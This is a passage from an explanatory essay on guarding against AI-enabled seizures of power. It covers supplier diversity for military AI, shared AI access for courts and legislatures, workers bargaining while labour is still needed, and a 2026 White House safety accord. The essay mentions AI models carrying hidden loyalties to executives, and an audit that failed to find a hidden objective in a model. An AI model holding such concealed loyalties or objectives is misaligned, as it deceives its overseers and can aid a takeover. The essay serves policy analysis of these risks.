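| Suppliers | Chance that at least one is disloyal | Chance that more than half are | Chance that all are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |

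If an army's machines come from more suppliers, plotters are much less likely to control most of them but more likely to control some, which can be enough to seize power if the rest stand aside. The loyal machines would therefore need orders to resist, and the suppliers would have to be independent of one another, which they would not be if they all built on the same model.

Having several suppliers protects a government from a company better than it protects the public from a government. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits. A leader who wanted AI without such limits could keep changing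 suppliers until one agreed to provide it. Forethought has a separate rule for this risk, that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Finally, developers could give courts, legislatures and other independent bodies access to the same AI as the executives and officials they are supposed to check. An opposition party could then use it to look for loopholes in a new emergency law. Wide access is risky, though, because the best systems might also help people make biological weapons. If one person in ten million would try, about a hundred people in a billion would, while giving access to a few hundred vetted institutions would add very little risk. Limiting access to such institutions seems the sensible compromise, though someone would still have to choose which ones qualify.

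Government oversight raises a similar problem, because an agency strong enough to control AI companies could give a president the means to take over. Forethought proposes giving the legislature its own technical experts and avoiding a single national AI project unless other dangers make it necessary.

One objection to all these measures is that a powerful leader could remove them. Forethought accepts this, but replies that a leader acting alone could not remove some of them, such as contract terms built into the software. It adds that many leaders would think of seizing power only if they saw an easy opportunity. This is plausible for a politician who drifts towards dictatorship, but less so for one who has planned it for years. Even a determined plotter, though, would have to remove several safeguards, perhaps in public, while human soldiers and officials could still refuse to cooperate.

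Forethought thinks that such measures could make the risk very low if work on them starts now, but nobody has measured their effect. Suppose they only halved the risk, from 23% to 11.5%. An exploited worker with 40 years at stake, who expected life under the rulers to be no better than death, should accept a delay of up to six and a half years to get them. A comfortable person should accept a delay of about 16 years. Some of the measures, such as buying from several suppliers, might need hardly any delay.

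### Bargaining while workers are needed

In 1960, when no ship could be unloaded without dockers, the dockers' union on the American West Coast agreed to let employers mechanise. In return, the employers paid about 5 million dollars a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed pay. Shipping containers later eliminated most of the work. The registered dockers did well out of the deal, although casual workers got much less. If the union had waited until then to negotiate, it would have had little to bargain with.

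The same reasoning applies to a whole country. Workers can demand a share of AI companies while a strike would still hurt the owners, and parliaments can limit robot armies while generals still need human troops. Owners could stop paying a yearly dividend once they no longer feared a strike, so workers would do better to demand voting shares and legal limits on who commands the machines. Even these would need courts and police willing to enforce them.

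Many of the people with the most at stake have little to bargain with. Garment workers in Bangladesh can strike against a factory, but an AI company in California does not need their labour. They would have to rely on workers and voters in rich countries, who may ask for a fund that pays only citizens of those countries.

### What companies and governments had done by late 2026

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, it asks each developer to do four things:

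1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, and block them from launching cyberattacks.
2. Put a dedicated team in charge of these controls.
3. Appoint an outside auditor to check that the controls work.
4. Set up an independent board committee to review the auditor's reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four, as Deutscher describes them, deals with seizures of power or hidden loyalties. An auditor could confirm that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack without checking whether it is secretly loyal to the chief executive.

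The accord originally had no deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed in December to form their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. They have no deadline for finishing the audits.

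The accord also doesn't define who may carry out an audit or what makes an auditor independent, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or limit the audit to the safest ones. Desai runs an auditing firm that would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is right. The team that failed to find the hidden objective in Anthropic's model had too little access, and a company could give its auditor just as little.

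Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord is voluntary and that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the accord a start. But Rugaber and colleagues report that, according to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time.

A US executive order in June directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system under which developers let the government use new models for up to thirty days before release, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Early access could help officials find dangerous abilities in time. It would also let the executive branch use the models before Congress, the courts and the public can, which is nearly the opposite of shared access.

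Some other governments have gone further than voluntary promises, though mostly to address different dangers. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. That protection could help expose a plot inside a company, as long as the company still has human employees. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to assess four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and humans losing control of AI. The list does not include a few people using AI to take control of everyone else.
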